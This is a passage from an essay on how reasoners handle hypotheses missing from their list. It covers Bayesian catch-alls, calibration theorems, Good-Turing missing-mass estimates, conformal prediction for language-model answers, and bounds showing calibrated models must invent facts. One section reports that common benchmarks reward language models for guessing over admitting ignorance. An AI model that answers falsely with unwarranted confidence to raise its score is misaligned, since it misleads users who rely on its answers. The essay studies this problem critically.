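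She could notice that something is wrong by checking how well her favourite hypothesis fits the data in absolute terms. A coin with a bias of 0.7 gives 36 or more heads in 40 tosses only about once in 390 attempts. In the comments on *G.A. Barnard*, an Error Statistics blog post about the 1962 debate between Barnard and Savage, the philosopher Deborah Mayo points out that a significance test of this kind lets a researcher declare a model inadequate without inferring a replacement. That is an advantage when the replacement isn't on her list. But the test does not give a probability that the list is incomplete, and someone has to decide how poor the fit must be before the model is declared inadequate.

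### Adding a catch-all to the coin example

Now let the researcher put 1% on "some other bias", spread evenly over every value from 0 to 1, and split the remaining 99% equally between 0.5 and 0.7. Averaged over all biases, the chance of a particular sequence with h heads in n tosses is

h! × (n − h)! / (n + 1)!.

Her sequence of 40 tosses has a probability of about 27 in 100 million under the catch-all and about 2.1 in 100 million under a bias of 0.7. The evidence is therefore about 12 times as probable under the catch-all, whose own probability rises from 1% to about 20%. If she tosses another 40 times and has 72 heads in 80, the ratio grows to about 920 and the catch-all's probability rises to about 95%. Her forecast of heads also improves, to 74% after 40 tosses and 88% after 80.

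This result makes the catch-all look better than it should, because she had already specified what it predicted. "Some other bias, all equally likely" is an ordinary statistical hypothesis. A real catch-all would also have to cover tosses that influence one another, a dishonest tosser, a faulty record and whatever else nobody has thought of, and there is no obvious way to average over all these possibilities. In the table, the catch-all's prior (its probability before the evidence) stays at 1% and only its predictions vary.

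| What the catch-all predicts | Its probability after 36 heads in 40 | Its probability after 72 heads in 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence is equally likely | under 1 in a million | under 1 in 10 billion |
| Every bias is equally likely | 20% | 95% |
| The bias is 0.9 | 68% | over 99% |
| Exactly the sequence that occurred | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Agreeing on a prior for the catch-all therefore settles very little, because a researcher can still get almost any answer by choosing the catch-all's likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. Salmon thought this likelihood was impossible to estimate.

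### Barnard's question

Barnard had raised this difficulty in 1962. When Savage proposed completing the list with "something else", Barnard asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and answered that we do not know. Savage admitted that such probabilities are particularly vague, which he called "an unpleasant reality". He still thought the method workable, provided one could say in good faith that "something else" was rather improbable. Lindley, defending a similar view, gave the other hypotheses a prior of ε, the letter mathematicians usually use for very small quantities. Barnard replied that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance" and that ε might be anything up to 1.

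Barnard also objected to comparing probabilities that depend on different lists of hypotheses. Suppose a statistician considers one set of alternatives for a penny and concludes that it has a one-third chance of being unbiased, then reaches the same figure for another penny using a different set. Lindley said that a third means the same thing in both cases and that he would bet at 2 to 1. Barnard answered that this is reasonable only for someone who knows that the conditions hold. He was right at least about calibration, because one list may contain the truth far more often than the other.

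Savage's proviso that "something else" should be improbable is not enough. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) give an example with an urn in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose among 26 theories, so that theory A has a probability of about 1/2, theory B 1/4, and so on down to theory Z at about 1.5 in 100 million. Under theory A, the urn holds 10^15 balls, one marked Z and the rest marked A. Theories B to Y are the same, except that each has its own letter in place of A. Under theory Z, every ball is marked Z.

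You draw a ball, and it is a Z. If you had left out the last few theories because they were so improbable, theory A would still seem about 50% likely, since every theory you kept makes the draw equally unlikely. In fact, A's probability has fallen to about 3 in 100 million, and theory Z is almost certain. Before the draw, the theories left out made up less than a millionth of the probability that A was false.

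It is easy to calculate the size of the mistake. Let R stand for everything left out and E for the evidence. Then a retained theory's probability is too high by a factor of

1 + [P(R) × P(E given R)] / [sum of P(H) × P(E given H) over the retained theories].

The factor is close to 1 if the fraction is small, which requires P(R) × P(E given R) to be small compared with the same product for the theories retained. P(R) itself need not be small. In the food inspector example, the fraction is about 6, even though the prior for contaminated strips is tiny.

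Fitelson and Thomason conclude that one may ignore improbable or unknown theories only if one is certain that no unknown theory makes the evidence very probable, or if some known theory already makes it reasonably probable. They suspect that surprising discoveries often meet neither condition. The second condition needs some care when the data are detailed. Even a bias of 0.9 gives the researcher's exact sequence of 40 tosses a chance of only about 2 in a million, while the hypothesis that this sequence was predetermined gives it a chance of 1. Michael Lew, another commenter on the Barnard post, says he would happily give such a hypothesis a prior of zero. Most people would agree, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes hypotheses constructed to fit the data exactly and still admits good ideas suggested by the data.

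### Taking new hypotheses out of the catch-all

In 1970 Abner Shimony, a physicist and philosopher, tried to avoid assigning a probability to the catch-all. In his "tempered personalism", scientists divide their probability among the hypotheses that someone has seriously proposed, and include new ones as people propose them. Each investigation has its own limited set of possibilities, and the rules of probability apply within it.

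John Earman, a philosopher of science, described the alternative in 1992 as "shaving off" new theories from the catch-all. When someone proposes a theory, its prior comes out of the catch-all's probability, and the older theories keep theirs. Earman worried that late arrivals would start so low that they would have little chance. If the catch-all starts at 10% and each new theory takes half of what is left, the first gets 5% and the tenth about 0.01%. He also rejected using Bayesian methods only between scientific revolutions, because if taking any probability from the catch-all counts as a revolution, revolutions happen "with monotonous frequency" (quoted in Aronowitz, *The Problem of New Theories*).

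Wenmackers and Romeijn turned these ideas into precise rules for what they call open-minded Bayesianism. The vocal version writes the catch-all into every calculation but leaves its values as symbols. With t again as its prior, and x as the chance of evidence E if it is true, the probability of a listed hypothesis H becomes

P(H given E) = (1 − t) × P(H given the list) × P(E given H) / [(1 − t) × P(E given the list) + t × x].

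Because t and x have no definite values, the answer has none either, but the ratios between the probabilities of listed hypotheses are still definite. When a new hypothesis is proposed, the reasoner takes some amount p from t and uses it as that hypothesis's prior, leaving t − p in the catch-all. She then recalculates everything as though the new hypothesis had been on the list from the start.

The silent version drops the symbols and treats every probability as conditional on the list. When a new hypothesis arrives, the reasoner gives it whatever current probability p she thinks is right, and multiplies the probabilities of the old hypotheses by (1 − p).

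Suppose the coin researcher thinks of a bias of 0.9 after her 40 tosses. If she is silent, she can simply give it 60%, which leaves 0.7 with almost all of the other 40%. If she instead goes back and gives all three biases equal priors, the tosses favour 0.9 over 0.7 by 105 to 1, and 0.9 gets about 99%. Wenmackers and Romeijn worry that the silent rule allows so much freedom that the old evidence may have no influence. They prefer a hybrid, in which the reasoner is silent until a new hypothesis appears and then reconstructs its prior. The hybrid also addresses Clark Glymour's 1980 puzzle about how evidence that scientists already have can support a theory they have only just thought of.

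All these agents avoid giving any hypothesis an unqualified probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn openly accept this drawback. It is a large one for calibration, because a forecaster who wants to be calibrated needs a value for t.

### Overfitted hypotheses and the loss of convergence

If an ordinary Bayesian gives the true hypothesis any positive prior, then with probability 1 their predictions converge on the true probabilities. This follows from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) asked whether the same guarantee holds for an open-minded Bayesian once someone has proposed the true hypothesis.

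If new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, the answer is yes, because from then on she is an ordinary Bayesian with a fixed list. If they never stop, she can fail. Suppose she is silently open-minded and the true bias of 0.9 is on her list, but every so often someone proposes a new hypothesis under which the next toss is certain to land tails. The rules of silent open-mindedness allow her to give each of these a probability of 20%. Her forecast of tails will then be at least 20% on infinitely many tosses, when it should be 10%.

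Sterkenburg and de Heide show that the hybrid version isn't safe, even though new hypotheses can only draw on a limited reserve. Their counterexample uses overfitted hypotheses, which match the past data perfectly because their inventors had already seen it. Suppose the coin is fair, the fair-coin hypothesis is on the list, and the catch-all holds 10% of the probability. Each new hypothesis takes half of what remains in this reserve. It gives probability 1 to all the results so far and then makes a badly wrong forecast for the next toss.

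The tenth hypothesis has a prior of only 0.01% when it arrives, as in Earman's worry. But suppose there have been 15 tosses since the ninth arrived, and that all the older hypotheses gave each of those tosses a 50% chance. Their likelihoods have then fallen by a factor of 2^15, or 32,768, while the tenth's has not fallen. Its odds against all the others combined are at least 3.2 to 1, so it receives a probability of at least 76% and spoils the next forecast. Each new hypothesis has half the prior of the one before, but waiting one more toss before introducing it offsets the difference. Sterkenburg and de Heide therefore have the opposite worry to Earman's, that new theories will keep gaining too much probability.

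This can happen even though the true hypothesis always keeps its share of the prior. Each time the researcher adds a hypothesis, she calculates as if it had been on her list from the beginning, but it contributed nothing to the forecasts she had already made. Taken together, her forecasts do not come from any single prior that includes the truth, so the theorem does not apply to them.

The fix is to stop giving new hypotheses credit for old data. In Sterkenburg and de Heide's forward-looking version, a new hypothesis is treated as though it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the researcher did. Its likelihood on those data equals the product of the probabilities she gave to each result just before it happened. It therefore starts with a probability equal to its prior, which can rise only if it predicts new results better than the other hypotheses. Together with a limited reserve,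 this restores convergence for forecasts of the next result. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that it also restores the stronger guarantee, for events arbitrarily far in the future, but have not proved it. The method comes from research on online learning, where a program must combine forecasters who join at different times.

The repair does not count the evidence that prompted a new hypothesis in that hypothesis's favour. The food inspector thought of contaminated strips because of the five positive tests, and Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted those tests to count. Under the forward-looking version, if she gave the new hypothesis 0.1%, she would still be at 0.1%, and she would need five more positive dishes to bring it to about 76%. That delay is a sensible protection against stories made up to fit the data, but contaminated strips are hardly such a story, and someone who has to decide tonight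 cannot wait for more dishes. The forward-looking version treats all new hypotheses the same way, whereas Aronowitz suggests that how we accommodate a new theory should depend in part on where it came from. That criterion seems right to me, though it is difficult to turn into a rule.

Endless overfitting is also a worst case. Sterkenburg and de Heide acknowledge that scientists normally look for new hypotheses only when the existing ones fit badly, and they leave open how to build that into the rules. Their guarantee also begins only once someone has formulated the true hypothesis, so it doesn't help a researcher who never thinks of 0.9.

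### Can orthodox Bayesianism handle awareness growth?

These rules depart from orthodox Bayesianism, which requires definite probabilities and allows them to change only by conditioning on evidence. Many philosophers think awareness growth requires some such departure. De Canson disagrees, and defends the catch-all against the objection that nobody can rationally assign it a probability.

The objection is that we cannot say what a catch-all contains, so we cannot tell how it relates to the evidence and have no basis for giving it a probability. De Canson replies that we can know a good deal about a proposition without being able to spell it out. Suppose someone who has only ever heard of novels and poetry collections is about to unwrap a book. If the friend who bought it loves experimental literature, the recipient has a good reason to expect something else. Conversely, propositions on the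 list can be very hard to assess. A layperson who hears that the two candidate theories in some part of physics are supersymmetry and quantum gravity may understand them no better than the catch-all "neither".

De Canson adds that an orthodox Bayesian can't avoid catch-alls. Anyone with a probability for "it is a novel or poetry" must also have one for its negation, whether or not they expect to learn about new kinds of book. When the recipient hears of short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else again". On this view, awareness always grows by refinement, which means splitting a possibility the person already recognised.

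Steele and Stefánsson think that some growth in awareness is expansion, in which the set of possibilities itself gets larger. A tenant deciding whether to buy a flat may have considered only whether the rent will rise, and then realise that the landlord might sell. They doubt that the tenant had previously entertained a proposition covering every other way the world might be, because that would require some grasp of the full range of possibilities. Many people also don't realise that they are unaware of anything. Steele and Stefánsson want their model to include such people, so they build the set of possibilities from what a person currently recognises. They allow a more modest catch-all for people who expect to discover something they have missed.

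I think de Canson is right that the number is sometimes available. The book example works because the recipient knows something about the friend that bears directly on "something else". It doesn't follow that Barnard's penny is any easier. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, takes a position between the two camps, arguing that a catch-all isn't generally required and should have neither a definite prior nor a definite likelihood. For calibration, the choice between refinement and expansion matters less than whether the person leaves room for error.

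In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which the ratios between the probabilities of old hypotheses should stay the same when a reasoner becomes aware of new possibilities. Wenmackers and Romeijn's rules satisfy it, but Steele and Stefánsson argue that it cannot hold in general. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, and an affair becomes less probable relative to the other old hypothesis, that they are just friends.

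An example with invented numbers shows why the ratio changes. Suppose you began with 5% for an affair and 95% for friendship, and thought the visit was 40% likely if they were having an affair and 1% likely if they were friends. Seeing the visit raises your confidence in an affair to 68%. You then realise that, if they are friends, there was a 10% chance that they were planning a party, which would also make the visit 40% likely. The chance of the visit given friendship rises from 1% to 4.9%, and your confidence in an affair falls to 30%. Both hypotheses were already on your list, but you had underestimated how likely the visit was if they were friends.

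Refinement can have the same effect. In another of their examples, a filmgoer is wondering whether the cinema will show a thriller or a comedy, and whether it will be in French or German. She then realises that the difficulty of the language also matters. She expects the cinema's owner to choose something simple, and she associates simple language with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more probable.

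A defender of the rule could say that "they are friends" meant something different before and after the party came to mind. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, and it does leave the rule with little use. I think the disagreement largely disappears once we consider how precise the hypotheses are. A coin bias of 0.7 fixes the chance of every sequence of tosses, so thinking of a new possibility can't change how it compares with a bias of 0.5. Most hypotheses outside statistics, like "they are friends", leave many details open. So the claim that a missing hypothesis doesn't affect comparisons within the list holds only when the listed hypotheses have definite likelihoods. Otherwise, thinking of a new possibility may change even their ranking.

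### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid (not the Dawid of the no-alternatives argument) proved that a coherent Bayesian must expect to be calibrated. Consider a forecaster with a probability for every possible sequence of results. Before each event she states p, its probability given everything she has seen so far. She then learns the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Pick out some of her forecasts by any rule that does not look ahead, such as all those between 65% and 75%. If the rule picks infinitely many, then she must give probability 1 to the statement that

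the average of (y − p) over the chosen forecasts tends to 0.

The proof treats her errors as winnings in a fair game. By her own probabilities, p is the expected value of y given the past, so the difference between y and p has an expected value of zero in each round, whatever happened before. The sum of these differences may move far from zero, but by a version of the law of large numbers, their average converges to zero.

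The coin researcher who listed only 0.5 and 0.7 satisfies Dawid's theorem. She was certain in advance that her forecasts would match the frequencies, but they settled at 70% while heads came up 90% of the time. The theorem is about her own probabilities, and she had given probability zero to a long-run frequency of 90%. Dawid thought the result damaged the idea that coherence is all rationality requires. It would be sensible for her to look at her record and start forecasting 90%, but her original probabilities gave her no way to do so. Wenmackers and Romeijn cite the result as a reason to be open-minded, since a standard Bayesian is overconfident in judging herself perfectly calibrated.

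In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot showed that, in a topological sense, every forecaster is miscalibrated on most of the sequences she might see. The result can be understood as a game in which two players take turns adding a finite run of results to an endless sequence of coin tosses. A property is typical if the second player can guarantee it whatever the first does. The second player adds tails whenever the forecaster gives heads a probability of at least 50%, and heads whenever she gives it less. If each of these runs is much longer than everything before it, she is badly miscalibrated after every one of the second player's turns, however long the game continues. Yet she is certain that she will be calibrated. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, also from 2013, Belot argued that similar theorems about convergence to the truth make a kind of arrogance compulsory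 for Bayesians.

Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues replied in 2018, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, that this topological standard undermines itself. The second player could also push the overall frequency of heads close to 0% on one turn and close to 100% on the next, so a typical sequence, in the same sense, has no long-run frequency. A forecaster who relied on typicality would have to be extremely confident that frequencies never settle down, which is no more modest than being certain that they do. Adam Elga had given a different answer in 2016, pointing out that the convergence theorems assume countable additivity, a rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities, and that Bayesians who do not accept this rule are free to doubt that they will converge.

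The reply by Cisewski and colleagues persuades me that being typical in Belot's sense is a poor reason to expect a sequence. It is a weaker answer to the case of the coin researcher, who was certain she was calibrated and was wrong, even though no adversary chose the tosses. If she had included the catch-all that spread 1% over every bias, she would have been just as certain, and her forecasts would have converged on 90%. But that catch-all covers only coins with a fixed bias. If the bias drifted, she could again be certain she was calibrated and be wrong.

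## Estimating the probability of an answer not yet seen

Someone who has seen many similar cases can often estimate how likely the next one is to have an answer that is not on the list, without naming any of the missing answers. This is the best reply to doubts that a catch-all hypothesis can have a definite probability, because the probability comes from counting.

### Counting what has appeared once

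Suppose a clinic has confirmed diagnoses for 1,000 patients, and 30 of the diseases in its records affected only one patient each. The chance that the next patient has a disease not yet in the records is about 30 in 1,000, or 3%. This is the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of all outcomes that have not appeared in a sample. Alan Turing devised the estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

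It works because any of the 1,000 patients could have come last. That patient's disease would have been new to the clinic only if none of the other 999 had it, which means it appears exactly once in the records. The share of patients whose disease appears only once therefore estimates how often a new patient will have a disease the clinic hasn't seen.

The algebra is short. Let p_j be the probability of outcome j. The chance that j is absent from n independent draws is (1 − p_j)^n, so the expected missing mass is

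M_n = Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^n.

The chance that j appears exactly once is n × p_j × (1 − p_j)^(n−1). If N₁ is the number of outcomes seen once, then

E[N₁] / n = Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^(n−1) = M_(n−1).

The expected value of N₁/n equals the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws, which is close to the expected missing mass after n draws unless n is very small. Calculating this estimate doesn't require knowing how many outcomes exist or how likely each one is.

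Researchers can apply this to a language model by asking it the same question repeatedly. Suppose that, out of 20 sampled answers, one answer occurs nine times, three occur twice each and five occur once. The estimated missing mass is 5/20, so another sample has about a 25% chance of producing an answer the model has not yet given. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) also estimates how much one more sample will reduce the missing mass. The estimate is 2N₂/n², where N₂ is the number of answers seen exactly twice and n is the number of samples. In this example it is 6/400, or 1.5 percentage points. The paper's method stops sampling when the estimated reduction is too small to justify another sample.

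*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses a worst-case bound that puts the estimate within 3√(ln 80 / n) of the true missing mass with 95% probability, where n is the number of draws. The margin is 0.6 percentage points for a million draws but more than 100 for twenty, so the bound guarantees nothing there. Typical errors are smaller. Noorani and colleagues found that the estimate followed the true value closely in simulations with 100 possible outcomes, though they warn that it is noisy with very few samples.

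The estimate also depends on which answers count as the same. If a model gives one answer in five different wordings, a naive count gives five answers, each seen once. Noorani and colleagues had a language model group the answers by meaning before they counted.

### The model's unseen answers and the unseen truth

A language model's answers are sampled from the model, not from the world as the clinic's patients are. The 25% in the example is therefore the chance that the model will give a new answer, not the chance that the correct answer is missing from those it has given so far. Its most frequent answer, which it gave nine times, may be correct, in which case the unseen 25% consists entirely of mistakes.

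Underestimating the missing mass is more dangerous than overestimating it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. With only two different answers in ten trials, at most one of them can have occurred just once, so the estimated missing mass is at most 10%. But the correct answer is 1, which the model never gave. The estimate does better when a model's guesses vary widely. Asked for Kalai's birthday, the same model gave three different dates in three attempts, so the estimated missing mass is 100%, and none of the dates was correct.

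Labelled cases, meaning questions whose answers the researcher already knows, partly close this gap because the researcher can count how often the correct answer was missing from the model's samples. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical example in which a model puts 60% of its probability on phrases that mean a patient needs urgent attention. After comparison with held-out cases, the calibrated probability that the patient's condition really is urgent might be 51%.

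### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to produce a guarantee. It returns a set of answers instead of a single one, and the user decides how often the set should contain the truth. Suppose the user wants 90% and has 99 labelled questions. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a score that is high when an answer looks implausible, such as 1 minus the model's probability for that answer.
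2. Compute the score of the correct answer to each of the 99 questions.
3. Sort these scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new question, include every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

For N labelled questions and a tolerated miss rate of α, the threshold is the score at rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is

Pr(the set contains the truth) ≥ 1 − α.

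If the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, then the score of the new question's correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which are no higher than the threshold. This holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, though a bad model produces larger sets.

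The guarantee holds on average over questions, so a method with 90% coverage might include the right answer 98% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones.

The fourth step also assumes that someone can score every possible answer. That is easy on a multiple-choice test, but on an open question the only candidates are the answers the model has produced. If the right answer is among a model's samples on only 80% of questions, no method of choosing among them can achieve 90% coverage.

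### Adding "everything else" to the set

Noorani and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the label "everything else" to the candidates, which stands for all the answers the model has not produced. A set that includes this label always contains the correct answer but gives the user very little information, so the method is designed to include it as rarely as possible.

Each sampled answer gets a score of 1 minus its estimated probability, and "everything else" gets 2 minus the estimated missing mass. Since the score for "everything else" is never below 1, it enters a set only after all the sampled answers. As the threshold rises, it enters first on the questions with the most estimated missing mass. Labelled questions fix the threshold in the usual way, and if the model never sampled the truth on one of them, that question gets the score of "everything else". The coverage guarantee therefore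 holds even though the missing mass describes the model's outputs and not the truth. A poor estimate only makes the sets less informative.

The researchers tested the method with Mixtral-8x7B on 300 school mathematics problems, and with LLaMA-3 8B on 250 questions about dates and 250 that asked it to name the shape drawn by a piece of graphics code. They used half of each collection for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. On the mathematics problems with a 95% target, coverage was 95% and 16% of the sets included the label "everything else". The researchers also adapted two earlier methods to use this label, and set their own method to draw about as many samples as those methods did. The earlier methods included the label in 70% and 61% of their sets.

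In these coverage figures, every set that includes "everything else" counts as a success, so all the misses come from sets without it. The last column of the table gives the miss rate among those sets, calculated from these figures.

| Questions | Target coverage | Actual coverage | Sets with "everything else" | Miss rate of the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90% | 89% | 0% | 11% |
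| Mathematics | 95% | 95% | 16% | 6% |
| Dates | 70% | 71% | 25% | 39% |
| Dates | 90% | 90% | 72% | 36% |
| Shapes | 70% | 70% | 20% | 38% |
| Shapes | 90% | 90% | 76% | 42% |

On the shapes questions with a 90% target, a list without "everything else" had about a 58% chance of containing the answer, though a user might assume the chance was 90%. The sets met the guarantee overall, but mostly by including "everything else", which amounts to declining to answer.

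The table also suggests that the estimated missing mass was a poor guide to which shapes questions the model had failed on. When the target rose from 70% to 90%, the method added "everything else" to many more sets, starting with the questions where the missing mass looked largest. If the right answer had been absent on those questions, the remaining sets should have missed much less often, but they missed about as often as before. The comparison is rough because the number of samples per question may have differed between targets, but the result is what one would expect from a model that often repeats the same wrong answer.

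Noorani and colleagues report that the sets list more answers as the target rises, until including "everything else" becomes unavoidable. The method then drops specific answers from the sets that include "everything else", since those answers add nothing.

### Never sampled, or sampled and discarded

A set without a catch-all can miss the truth because the model never produced it, or because the method filtered it out. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, estimate these risks separately. Let f be the chance that none of the model's samples is acceptable, and let s be the chance that the filter discards every acceptable answer when there was at least one. Then

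Pr(miss) = f + (1 − f) × s.

If sampling failed on F of N labelled questions, an upper bound on f is (F + 1)/(N + 1). Sampling is as likely to fail on the new question as on any of the others, so its chance of failing there equals the expected share of failures among all N + 1 questions. The extra 1 in the numerator covers the case where it fails on the new question. The bound holds on average over possible sets of labelled questions, but not for each particular set.

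A conformal threshold controls s. An answer's score is 1 minus its share of the samples, so the answers that the model repeats least are removed first. Some earlier methods, such as ConU, calibrate this threshold only on questions where sampling succeeded. MiRD also includes the failures and gives them the maximum score of 1. The labelled questions then differ from the new questions on which sampling succeeds, but the error is conservative because a higher threshold can only enlarge the sets.

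The main tests used 8,000 trivia questions, eight open models and 500 random splits. In one comparison, the researchers counted an answer as acceptable if a separate model judged that it implied the reference answer or was implied by it, and that the two did not contradict each other. LLaMA-3.1 8B gave no acceptable answer to 17.8% of the questions in five samples and to 10.7% in twenty. The 70B version failed on 6.9% and 4.5%. The bound on f was never more than 0.04 percentage points above the measured rate. The estimate was therefore very accurate, but taking four times as many samples eliminated only 35–40% of the failures.

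The choice of grading rule mattered at least as much. When the researchers instead accepted any answer close enough in meaning to the reference, the 8B model's failure rate with five samples ranged from 1.1% to 13.5%, depending on how close they required the answer to be. Any claim about the probability that the right answer is missing therefore needs to specify which answers count as right.

If the user allows a 10% chance of filtering out the truth, the combined bound for the 8B model with five samples is 10% + 0.9 × 17.8%, or about 26%, so the set is guaranteed to contain an acceptable answer only about 74% of the time. With twenty samples, the guarantee is about 80%. In both cases, more than 10% of the labelled questions have the maximum score, so the threshold is also at its maximum and the filter discards nothing. The actual miss rate therefore equals the sampling failure rate, and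 MiRD cannot go below that rate without a catch-all.

MiRD's sets were larger than ConU's on the trivia questions. They were also generally larger on hard questions, where the model's top answer was wrong, than on easy ones. This is useful because users can tell from a long list that the model's uncertainty is high. Hu and colleagues found similar results on 7,983 questions about supplied passages and on 2,000 questions that real users had asked.

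### Why a calibrated model invents facts

The Good-Turing estimate also helps explain why language models generate false statements. Kalai and Vempala, in a paper first circulated in 2023, consider a model trained only on true documents, each containing at most one arbitrary fact, such as what a certain person ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. Far more of the statements missing from these documents are false than true, and nothing in the data indicates which are which.

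Here, "calibrated" describes how often a model generates statements, not how much confidence it attaches to them. A model is calibrated in this sense if all the statements it generates with a given probability have an average frequency in real text equal to that probability. Models learn to approximate this in pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict text.

Let m be the share of training facts that appear exactly once. By the Good-Turing argument, a new document from the same source has a probability of about m of stating a fact that was not in the training data. A calibrated model must therefore give a total probability of about m to statements it has never seen. Almost all of those are false, so it generates falsehoods at a rate of about m. More precisely, if certain regularity conditions hold, then with 99% probability

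rate of invention ≥ m − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. Suppose there are a million reports of lunches, half of them describe a lunch that appears only once, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. A perfectly calibrated model would then invent at least 49% of the lunches it described.

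Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound cannot be much higher in general. A program that usually repeats facts from its training data, but picks an unseen statement at random with probability m, is almost perfectly calibrated and makes up facts at a rate of no more than m.

The bound does not apply to facts that follow from a rule. Nobody may have written down that 17 is less than 124,398, but a model that has learned how numbers work can still state it correctly. The bound also does not explain invented book titles, because real titles usually appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that those errors may come from models' limited capacity.

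The paper's title makes the result sound more discouraging than it is. Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model with only pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But they point out that it is easy to build a system that never invents anything, by giving it a database of answers and a calculator and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. That system is uncalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because its output does not resemble ordinary text, but it can still be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense. Conversely, a model that picks a birthday at random and reports a confidence of 1 in 365 is probably wrong but not overconfident.

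Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that calibration is not essential to the argument. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. Let K be the largest possible number of facts and U the number of unseen statements. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

rate of invention ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU)).

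If K/U is 1 in 10,000, then with 99% probability at least 99% of the model's new statements are false. Making the model less calibrated does not help unless it also produces fewer new statements. More training data does not help either if the model keeps producing them.

Das and Srivastava also trained very simple models on 2,350 short customer reviews. These models choose each word based on the few words before it. The share of outputs that were novel closely tracked the share that a human and four language models judged not to be reviews. This is weak evidence about modern systems, because such simple models have little ability to produce new text that makes sense.

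The bounds depend on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which rules out any pattern a model could learn. That assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but not for arithmetic or for a diagnosis that a physician could work out from the symptoms. The bounds therefore apply much less to missing answers that one could reach by reasoning than to those that one can only look up. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce falsehoods without stopping the model from saying new things.

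### Tests that reward guessing

Training after the first stage could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most of them give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average and abstaining is worth nothing, so a model scores best if it always guesses. Reserving probability for an answer it cannot name adds nothing to its score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

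"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question include a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining earns 0, so answering has a positive expected score only if the model's confidence is above t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% confident should abstain, because its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. At 95% confidence, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so the model should answer.

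The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show how much of actual models' guessing is due to test scores. Measuring that would require training the same model under both scoring rules. Both Kalai papers reproduce OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after further training. This fits the argument, although the further training changed many other things. Penalties would also do little to prevent the miscounted Ds if the model is confident in its wrong answers.

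### When new cases are unlike the old ones

All these methods assume that new cases resemble old ones. The clinic's 3% estimate is of no use once a new virus arrives, because last year's patients came from a population without that virus.

A guarantee can fail when the mix of cases changes, even if each kind of case is as difficult as before. Suppose a diagnostic model never produces the right diagnosis for 5% of routine patients and 50% of puzzling ones. If 10% of the labelled cases are puzzling, the overall failure rate is 9.5%, and with enough cases the bound on f will be close to that. But physicians may consult the model only about puzzling patients, and then it fails half the time. Nothing in the calculation would reveal this change in the mix.

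If the labelled cases include enough puzzling patients, the hospital can compute a separate bound for them. If they include none, it needs new labelled cases. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial shift may require recalibration. Dixon recommends using a calibrated estimate only within the range where it has been validated, and otherwise abstaining or asking for human review. Both remedies require someone to notice the change. The food inspector might have a thousand confirmed results from last year and still not realise that her supplier has changed the test strips. Her judgement that this year's tests are like last year's is also a hypothesis, and she may not have thought of the ways it could be false.

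Recalibration also takes time, because the bound (F + 1)/(N + 1) cannot fall below 1/(N + 1) even with no failures. Reducing the bound to 1% therefore requires at least 99 labelled cases of the new kind. When a situation has no precedent, N is zero and the bound is 100%.

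## Experiments that leave the right answer off the list

To study missing hypotheses, researchers delete the right answer from a list of possible answers and see where its probability goes. A reasoner who allows properly for gaps in the list should move that probability to "something else". Psychologists have run this experiment on people since the 1970s, and computer scientists now run versions of it on language models.

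### Why a car will not start

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree for a car that will not start. The tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and vandalism or mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged under each branch.

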